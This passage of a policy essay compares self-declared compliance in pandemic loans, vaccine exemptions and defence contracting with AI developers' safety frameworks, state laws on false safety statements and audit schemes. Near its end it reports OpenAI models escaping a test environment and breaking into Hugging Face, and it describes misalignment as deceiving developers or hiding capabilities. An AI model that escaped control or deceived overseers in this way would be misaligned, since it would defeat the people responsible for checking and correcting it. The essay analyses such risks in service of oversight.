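Businesses can also game thresholds. If a business must document any request above $150,000, it can ask for exactly $150,000 or split its request in two. Aman-Rana and colleagues describe Dinesh Sah, who fraudulently obtained more than $17 million in PPP money. He filed fifteen applications with eight lenders, so no single lender saw them all. The government can add related claims together, as the SBA did for affiliated companies, but someone has to discover that the claims are related.

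The last route, open to declarants who write their own standards, is to make a standard too vague to check. An AI developer might promise to delay a release if it "judges that the risks significantly outweigh the benefits." It could keep that promise while releasing almost anything, because nobody else can say what its judgement should have been. If it instead promised not to release a model that solved more than five of fifty specified hacking tasks, an auditor could run the tasks. Developers can have honest reasons for being vague, since nobody yet knows how to measure some risks, and a precise threshold chosen too early may measure the wrong thing. But a vague standard protects dishonest developers just as much as honest ones. The PPP's requirement that a loan be "necessary" had the same weakness, and Griffin points out that none of his team's measures of misreporting were designed to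 test it.

### Vaccine exemptions

Some US states make it much easier than others to exempt a schoolchild from vaccination. Saad Omer and colleagues compared states' exemption rates from 1991 to 2004. The average rate of nonmedical exemptions rose from 0.99% to 2.54% in states that allowed exemptions for personal beliefs, but did not change significantly in states that allowed only religious ones. After adjusting for demographic differences, they found roughly 50% more whooping cough in states that granted exemptions easily. A later paper, *Parental attitudes and perceptions associated with childhood vaccine exemptions in high-exemption schools*, cites studies that link more demanding procedures to fewer exemptions, and easy procedures to lower vaccination coverage and more measles. *Non-medical exemptions and state-level variation in kindergarten MMR vaccination coverage, United States*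 finds that, from 2016 to 2024, states with more nonmedical exemptions had markedly lower coverage.

These studies show that exemption rates are correlated with procedures, but they don't measure how much parents lie. A parent who claims a personal-belief exemption because she distrusts vaccines is telling the truth. Some parents sign a form because it's easier than arranging a doctor's appointment, and a longer form may persuade them to make the appointment without exposing any lies. A state may also have easy procedures because many of its voters object to vaccines, in which case the objections explain the law instead of the reverse. State averages also hide differences between counties under the same law. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* cites rates of 15% to 25% in some counties of states with personal-belief exemptions.

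North Carolina is an exception. It allowed only religious exemptions, but parents could get one by writing a sentence saying they had a bona fide religious belief against immunization. School officials didn't ask what the belief was, though they could refer suspicious cases to the state. Knight reported in *Religious Exemptions to North Carolina’s Childhood Immunization Requirements* (2004) that only about 0.025% of the state's children, or one in 4,000, had religious exemptions. So an easy procedure does not always produce many claims. Few North Carolina parents may have wanted an exemption at the time, which would make g in the deterrence condition low for most of them. Some who did want one may have been unwilling to lie about their religion, whatever the value of p.

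Knight also describes behaviour that looks more like gaming. Some parents raised a religious objection only on appeal, after their requests for a medical exemption had failed. Such an objection could be sincere, since a parent with two reasons might start with the one a doctor can certify. But the timing is suspicious, and officials in North Carolina could take it into account. Courts in Wyoming and Florida had ruled that officials there could not inquire into parents' sincerity at all, because the legislatures had not authorised it. Officials in those two states would have had to accept the religious objection despite its timing.

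The direct evidence of false religious claims comes from surveys of parents' reasons and from people who admitted making such claims. Reiss quotes a witness who told Massachusetts legislators that she had used the religious exemption because she thought the vaccine was unnecessary, although vaccination didn't go against her religion. Reiss believes that misuse is widespread, and Laycock, who has often supported religious exemptions in other disputes, accepts that many such claims are false. That seems plausible, but neither estimates the share of claims that are false, and activists who boast of having lied are not a random sample of parents.

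### Paycheck Protection loans

The PPP produced much better data, because the SBA published details of every loan. In *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023) compared those details with other records and flagged four warning signs: companies missing from state business registers, multiple businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and large conflicts with the number of jobs the same business had reported to another relief program. They then tested the flags against further evidence and found, for example, that borrowers with flagged loans were more likely to have felony records. They also found 938 loans in downtown Chicago of exactly $20,000 each for "miscellaneous crop farming."

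They flagged 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion, out of about 11.5 million. *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at Griffin's university, puts the share at 12% of all loans and 23% of those from fintech lenders, which operate mainly online. The SBA was forgiving more than 90% of the suspicious loans, about the same rate as for the others. The flagged share grew to four times its initial level by the program's end in May 2021. By then, borrowers and lenders had had time to learn how little anyone checked. The usual defence of light checking, that businesses needed money immediately in spring 2020, was also weaker because the need had become less urgent.

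The strongest criticism came from the economist Dominitz (2022) in *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud*. Blueacorn, a company that arranged loans for two of the lenders the study singled out, paid for his work. Dominitz argues that the flags pick out one-person businesses run from home, whether or not they are honest. Among businesses that borrowed through Blueacorn's partner lenders, about 99.8% reported a single job and over 90% used a home address. At traditional banks, about 35% reported a single job. Two honest freelancers in the same building could set off the multiple-loans flag. He also notes that the estimate of questionable loans kept changing. It was 1.8 million in the draft that Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021) circulated under the study's title, and 2.1 million and then 1.5 million in later versions.

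Griffin, who also runs a firm that investigates financial fraud, replies to part of this. His team still found more flags among fintech loans after controlling for the type of borrower, and two fintech lenders with many small customers, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of flagged loans. This is fairly convincing evidence that lenders' practices mattered. It doesn't address Dominitz's best point, that nobody has measured how many flagged loans were fraudulent or how many fraudulent loans escaped the flags. The $64.2 billion is therefore an estimate of suspicious lending, and actual fraud could be lower or higher.

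The SBA's inspector general looked for a simpler violation and found that 4,260 borrowers had been approved for more than one loan by August 2020, at a cost of about $692 million. SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023) says that 86% of the likely fraud in its four main relief programs originated in the first nine months of the pandemic. Griffin's finding that the share of suspicious loans in one program rose over time is compatible with this, because the SBA was adding up dollars across several programs.

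None of this isolates the effect of a scrutiny limit, because the same weak checks applied to nearly everyone. Aman-Rana and colleagues come closer by using a change in the rules. In January 2021 the SBA began offering second loans to businesses whose revenue had fallen by more than 25%. Businesses asking for more than $150,000 had to send documents proving the fall, while those asking for less only had to keep them. The researchers compared businesses with first loans above $150,000 to those with smaller first loans, before and after the change. They looked mainly for loans that exceeded the legal maximum for the business's number of employees.

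Excess loans became rarer in both groups, but their rate fell by half a percentage point more among the businesses that now faced the document rule. Excess loans were already rare, so this extra drop equals 63% of the average rate in the comparison group. A cluster of loans also appeared at and just below $150,000, where there had been no cluster in 2020. About 90% of the larger borrowers with clean records still took more than $150,000 the second time. Those with earlier irregularities were 11 to 14 percent less likely to do so, depending on the type of irregularity. The researchers estimate that the document rule prevented $744 million in excess payments.

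However, suspicious borrowers were more likely than others to come back for a second loan, though they asked for less. The threshold reduced their fraud but didn't stop it, and they learned from it how much they could take without sending proof.

The size of the effect is uncertain. This is a working paper, and a business that received too much in 2020 through a clerical error would probably have asked for less next time anyway. The effect is also smaller when the researchers compare only businesses with first loans between $100,000 and $200,000. But clerical errors would not explain why so many loans were just under the threshold.

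### Defence contractors' security scores

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US Defense Department must meet 110 security requirements. For years the department mostly relied on their word. In 2019 its inspector general examined a small group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required protections such as multifactor authentication and strong passwords. Since late 2020, many contractors have also had to report a score from −203 to 110.

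Sometimes an outsider also scores a company's systems. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the right score was −142. According to the Justice Department, the company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case, which began with a whistleblower. The first score could have been an honest mistake, because the requirements are technical and easy to misread, but that doesn't explain why the company left the score uncorrected for eleven months after the consultant's report.

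These cases show that large errors can persist for years when nobody outside the company checks. They can't show how often contractors overstate their security, because the inspector general didn't choose contractors at random and prosecutors pursue the worst discrepancies they hear about.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. Contractors with less sensitive information still assess themselves, and a senior official must affirm the result every year. As the program phases in, many contractors with more sensitive information will need an assessment by an accredited outside organisation. The department thus accepts self-assessment where a false score would do less damage.

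### When checking costs more than it saves

Checks also burden people who are telling the truth. Aman-Rana and colleagues cite several US studies in which application and reporting requirements kept poor households from benefits they were entitled to. But a study in Indonesia found that small hurdles mostly discouraged people who didn't qualify for cash payments. Whether hurdles mainly deter eligible or ineligible people depends on which group finds them harder to clear.

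Their model of the $150,000 rule separates the two effects. Every business that crosses the line has to do the paperwork, and a fraudulent one also faces a higher expected punishment. More burdensome paperwork gives all businesses more reason to stay below the line, while documents that are better at exposing fraud give only fraudulent businesses more reason to do so. The mix of businesses just below the line therefore shows which effect is stronger. If it resembles the whole population, the rule mainly adds paperwork. In the PPP, businesses with earlier irregularities were overrepresented just below the line, which suggests that the documents worried fraudsters more than they burdened everyone else. This makes sense, because any business that pays taxes should already have had records of its revenue.

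The hundred declarations can show when a check stops being worthwhile. Suppose now that each declaration supports a loan, and that the government would lose the full amount on every false one. A truth test costs $2,000 per declaration, or $200,000 in all. It finds ten false declarations, as before, but it also wrongly flags four of the 80 true ones (5%). Those four borrowers each spend $5,000 clearing their names. Two other honest businesses see the paperwork and never apply, so each misses out on a loan it should have had.

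If the loans are for $20,000, the test prevents $200,000 in losses and costs $260,000. If they are for $150,000, it prevents $1.5 million in losses and costs $520,000. It breaks even at a loan size of $27,500. The result also depends on how common false declarations are. If only two of the hundred were false, the test would find one of them and still drive away two honest applicants, so it would do more harm than good at any loan size. These figures don't count liars who don't apply because they expect a check. Counting them could make the test worthwhile for somewhat smaller loans.

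The harm from delay is harder to estimate. A three-week review doesn't help a business that will close in two, and in April 2020 many owners thought they were in that position. Paying first and checking later avoids the delay, but it deters fraud only if borrowers expect the check to happen. The SBA guaranteed an audit only for loans above $2 million.

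## What AI developers declare and when a declaration is unlawful

AI developers have unusual freedom to choose which safety standards they declare they meet. Three US states have passed laws against materially false statements about catastrophic risk or those standards, but the laws excuse some honest mistakes. The European Union sets more of the requirements itself but mostly lets companies declare their own compliance.

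### Who writes the standard

The most important declaration is the developer's safety framework, which the state laws call a frontier AI framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or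 by evading control.

The legislature chose the ten topics, and the developer decides almost everything else. For example, the developer must explain how it sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but it can choose any thresholds. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

Developers also publish a transparency report with each new model, often inside a longer document called a system card. California's SB 53 requires a large developer's report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators, and other steps it took to follow its framework. The state sets these topics, but the developer chooses the tests and how much to say about them. SB 53 deems a developer that puts the information in a system card to have met the publication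 requirement. The Paycheck Protection Program also used the word "deem" to give small borrowers their safe harbour, but in SB 53 the word settles only where the information may appear, not whether it is true.

On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a looser set of promises at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies. Each signatory can therefore largely decide what counts as keeping its promises. For example, a week-long review of one model and a year-long audit of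 the whole company might both qualify.

Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects to letting companies define "safe enough" and then judge whether they have reached it. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises. She points out that in financial auditing an independent board writes the accounting rules, and nobody thinks a listed company should write its own. She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, on "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Finding such capabilities could have forced the company into an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

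The policy writer Dean Ball sees SB 53's open-endedness as an advantage because the technology changes too fast for legislators to pick the best standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the standards. But an expert body outside the companies could revise its standards much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so Ball's argument is stronger against statutory thresholds than against outside standards in general.

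A company that writes its own safety standards can publish more than one. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's existing Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If only the new document counts as Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without violating its legal duty to follow its framework. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit that definition too.

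Developers usually both write and interpret their own standards. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to coding models. The precise limit made the discrepancy easy for outsiders to see, but xAI still decided which models it covered.

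### The bans on false statements

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework. "Materially" should exclude trivial errors, such as a misspelled benchmark. "Misleading" should cover some literally true statements, such as a developer's claim that its public model is low-risk when its staff use a riskier version.

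New York and Illinois copied these bans almost word for word. New York's are in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Illinois's are in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly). The bill's engrossed text is an intermediate version of the law that the governor signed in July 2026. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the codified *RAISE Act* (New York State Senate, 2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit provisions start a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

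In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In all three states, the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. None of the laws specifies how to count violations, so a false sentence that appears in ten system cards might be one violation or ten.

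Gallagher considers California's maximum penalty of $1 million too low to deter anyone. It equals about 26 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the annual rate she cites of nearly $20 billion. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but even that would have been less than four and a half hours of revenue. A judgment that frightened away customers might still cost a company much more than the penalty.

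Smaller frontier developers are forbidden to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalties for such statements in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. To fine a smaller developer, an attorney general would need another law, such as a consumer protection statute.

### "In good faith and reasonable"

All three laws exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances." The statement must meet both conditions. The California committee analysis lists this exception among the amendments to the bill. Wilson Sonsini calls Illinois's version a "good-faith exemption," and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it a "good-faith exception," but both names omit the reasonableness requirement.

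The exception protects "a statement," so a company with an excellent record still has to defend the particular sentence in dispute. "Was made" refers to when the developer made the statement. A reassuring claim does not lose its protection because a researcher discovers a dangerous capability six months later, but repeating the claim after the discovery would be making a new statement.

The laws do not define "good faith," but it ordinarily means honesty, so this half of the exception tests whether the developer was sincere. "Reasonable" adds an objective test of whether a sensible developer could have said the same thing on the same evidence. "Under the circumstances" lets a court consider which tests existed, how long they would have taken and how much harm an error could do.

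The good-faith exception applies only to the bans on false statements. All three laws separately penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, even if it acted in good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably believed it had run every test its framework required could lawfully say so and still face a penalty for a test it missed.

Suppose a developer declares that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, and the claim is false. The table compares the law firms' shorthand, taken literally, with the actual wording.

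| What lay behind the false claim | If honesty were enough | If the claim must also be reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good tests missed the capability | Excused | Excused |
| The developer ran no tests but sincerely believed the claim | Excused | Probably not excused |
| The tests were reassuring, but the executive who signed didn't believe them | Not excused | Not excused |
| The developer knew about the capability | Not excused | Not excused |

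The two readings differ only over the developer that ran no tests. Its executives might explain that the previous model was harmless and that they expected the same of this one. That could be reasonable for a minor update, but it would be much harder to defend for a far more capable model if suitable tests were available and took only a few days. If the declaration only had to be honest, the developer would be safer not running the tests, because after a bad result it could no longer honestly say it expected the model to be harmless.

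An earlier version of the RAISE Act was closer to an honesty-only rule. According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an unofficial summary, it prohibited large developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. Under that wording, New York would have had to prove that the developer knew its untested claim was false, and the developer did not know this.

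Courts will also have to decide whom to compare a developer with. If no company has a good test for some danger, a claim that rests on a poor test may look reasonable by the industry's standards. In the *T.J. Hooper* negligence case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most tugs didn't have them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and a judge could take the same view of safety testing. Developers can reduce their legal risk by saying that they ran three specific tests and found no sign of a capability, rather than that the model doesn't have it.

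### Evidence before the claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has a stricter rule about evidence. Its substantiation doctrine, which dates from a 1972 case about a sunburn lotion, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company without one violates the law even if it sincerely believed the claim, and even if the claim later turns out to be true.

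If the developer's untested claim about biological weapons turns out to be true, a state attorney general would have to argue that it was misleading, perhaps because readers would assume someone had run tests. The FTC could base its case on the lack of testing alone.

The evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. For a claim about biological weapons, the potential harm alone would justify demanding strong evidence. A company that cites a particular kind of support, for example by saying "tests show," must have at least that support.

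The FTC has applied the doctrine to AI products. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate without adequate evidence. In independent testing on general-purpose writing, the detector had been 53% accurate.

The doctrine fits safety declarations less well, because it developed around advertising and the FTC has to show that a claim matters to consumers. A developer could argue that few customers read its framework or choose a chatbot because of it, though this argument would be weaker if the same claim appeared in a product announcement. The FTC generally can't collect a civil penalty for a first violation of this kind. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. The doctrine is stricter than the state laws on untested claims, but the punishment for a first violation may be milder.

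### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act treats AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must sign an EU declaration of conformity before selling it. The declaration states that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, so a model's developer might never sign a declaration of conformity, while a company that built a hiring tool on the model would have to. Gallagher notes that developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI take on obligations to publish a framework and follow it, like those in the US state laws.

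For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses itself through a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management system, compares the AI system's technical documentation with the EU AI Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. No outside body takes part, so the provider makes the first decision about whether it has met the requirements.

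Many of the requirements are general, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU fills in the details with harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies sit on the committees that draft the standards and can influence the result, but no single developer controls it. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. For example, if a standard described how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy, a provider that followed it would not also have to prove that the method satisfied the Act.

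This presumption limits scrutiny less than the safe harbour for small pandemic loans did, because regulators can rebut it. They can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. A provider of a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may check its own compliance (known as internal control) if it applies the standards fully. Otherwise, it generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved.

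A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it is for one of the listed uses. The Act allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but software that profiles the applicants is always high-risk. The provider must write down its reasoning before selling the system and give it to regulators who ask. This may be the most valuable declaration a provider can make, because it removes most of the other requirements. If regulators disagree, they can treat the system as high-risk and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

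The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, kept this basic design but postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in certain products that the EU already regulates, such as toys, from August 2, 2028. One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay was that the harmonised standards were late.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

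OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and within a week a watchdog accused the company of violating SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities are in areas such as cybersecurity. The company has promised to release models that reach the High level only with safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported.

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards." It did this as a precaution, without claiming to know that the model was that capable. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks, so OpenAI could not rule out the possibility.

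One safeguard in the framework concerns misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without this safeguard. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguard only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI had explained this interpretation in the system card. It said that indirect tests had shown no such autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

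Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. According to Gallagher, the AI commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz also concluded that the language was clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

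OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It assumed that the model had dangerous hacking ability because it could not rule this out, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy. The difference is partly justified, because the hacking tests had come back positive and the autonomy tests had not. But the system card also credits the model with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons," which makes the negative finding on autonomy less convincing. That phrase doesn't settle the matter, because writing code for hours under a user's direction isn't the same as operating independently.

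If OpenAI's framework required the misalignment safeguard for every model at the High level in cybersecurity, leaving it out violated SB 53, even if OpenAI sincerely read the text differently. If the text was ambiguous, a court would have to choose a reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour OpenAI's critics if a court treated a framework the same way. But courts are also often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would have an outside verifier identify unclear passages in a framework every year.

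OpenAI's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards" is a separate problem, because the good-faith exception could apply to it. If OpenAI honestly held a reasonable interpretation, the statement was lawful even if a court would have preferred another one. Gallagher notes that OpenAI concedes on page 29 of the system card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This helps OpenAI, because anyone who read that far would have known about the problem. But it also shows that OpenAI knew about the problem before the release, when it could still have rewritten the framework and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows.

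The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. When she returned to the dispute in July, she mentioned no official finding (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). She called the framework a voluntary commitment in that article, but in her first she had called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI chose what to promise but SB 53 requires it to comply with the framework it publishes.

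Earlier that month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, reportedly operating on their own for days. The incident made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that its newer models lacked the autonomy that would trigger the safeguard, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguard was.

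Johnston and others also thought the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But Johnston saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels," and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the definition, but promised to publish a technical report after its review.

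## What audit laws let an outsider examine

The state laws against false safety statements work only if someone discovers that a statement is false, and an audit law gives that job to an outsider. Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Advocates pushed for the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law includes it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The California and New York laws require large developers to explain in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers describe this policy themselves and are not obliged to hire an auditor.

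New York could still add audits through A. 11636. The State Assembly sent the bill to its Committee on Science and Technology on July 29, 2026, and it was still there at the end of the month. It will lapse with the legislature's two-year session at the end of the year unless both houses pass it first. In Congress, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was with two House committees in early September. The act would require a compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, a second assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor with a government licence. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to examine general-purpose AI models itself.

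| Scheme | Compulsory? | What the auditor must decide | Guaranteed access | Redactions | Who can see the full report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Whether the developer substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer makes and explains them | The developer and the auditor |
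| New York A. 11636 (bill) | Yes, every year | Whether the developer followed its framework, redacted lawfully and made statements that match the findings | Everything filed with the state, unredacted published documents, other necessary materials | The verifier checks those in the developer's own documents | State officials, on request |
| California SB 813 (law) | No | Nothing fixed | None | No rule for audit reports | No rule |
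| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Yes, every year | Whether the developer substantially followed its framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | The developer makes and explains them | Probably one federal official |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (bill) | Yes, at least every six months | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate | The same, unredacted | Only in the public version, and officials can challenge them | Federal officials |
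| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (law) | The Commission decides when to look | Whether the provider complies, or what large-scale risks the model poses | Information on request, and the model itself | The Commission must protect trade secrets | The Commission |

None of these schemes bars an auditor from testing whether a declaration is true, whereas American courts may not test whether a religious belief is true. The schemes' limits on auditors are narrower, and some are easy to miss.

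### From immunity to evidence in California

California's scheme is voluntary. Under its first draft, SB 813 as it stood in 2025, state-approved private bodies would have certified AI models, and the developer of a certified model would have gained civil immunity for harm the model caused. This safe harbour, much like the one for small pandemic loans, would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

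The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no immunity provision. It also omits the state AI safety commission proposed in another draft, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) summarises alongside the signed text. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating IVOs by January 1, 2028. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

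That wording covers having an audit, whatever the result. Suppose a model helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. The developer can tell the jury that it hired an auditor. The hospital can answer that the auditor never looked at hacking, or that the auditor warned about it and the developer did nothing. Under the 2025 draft, a certificate could have ended the case before anyone heard that answer. The change also gives developers less reason to volunteer for what the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls a "voluntary flexible framework."

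Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time. From January 1, 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI rules must join a public registry, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid financial interests that would impair their independence, and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. These rules make auditors more trustworthy but don't give them any right of access.

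Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries that companies will test their models as a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements for audits can prevent that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks legal requirements encourage companies to do the minimum. He told Jefferson Public Radio, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that they can also make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. He may well be right about companies that would have welcomed an auditor anyway. But a voluntary scheme would miss companies that refuse to take part, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

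AI audits may not stay voluntary in California for long. In September, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced AI companies and whether to define an adequate audit. Their recommendations, which he released on November 18, would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state license auditors and revoke their licences, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

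### What the auditor can see

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which should include the logs of those tests. It doesn't mention people or computer systems, so it is less clear whether the auditor could question the engineer who ran the tests or repeat a few of them. A court might read "materials" broadly, because the law also tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and financial auditors routinely question staff and repeat procedures. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids the problem by listing personnel and systems as well as materials and records.

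Illinois also lets the developer make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Some of these restrictions are sensible, since a criminal could use a list of a model's weaknesses. But an auditor who has to compare 300 test logs with a forty-page framework from memory will miss things, and without copies nobody can check the auditor's work later. The law doesn't require the restrictions to be proportionate. It also doesn't specify what auditors should conclude when a restriction prevents part of the audit, although their reports must describe what kind of information they reviewed.

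The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit would allow the same restrictions. Its rules for IVOs are stricter on developers, whose security measures would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting confidential information. The IVO would also have to report any material limit on its access. Reporting takes almost no effort, and it discourages refusal because a developer that withholds its test results can expect the government to learn of it. New York's A. 11636 would give regulators until July 1, 2028 to decide how much access a meaningful audit needs.

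In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for companies to give several outside groups the same access that the companies' own safety employees have, Jefferson Public Radio reports. No US law or bill described here requires quite that much access.

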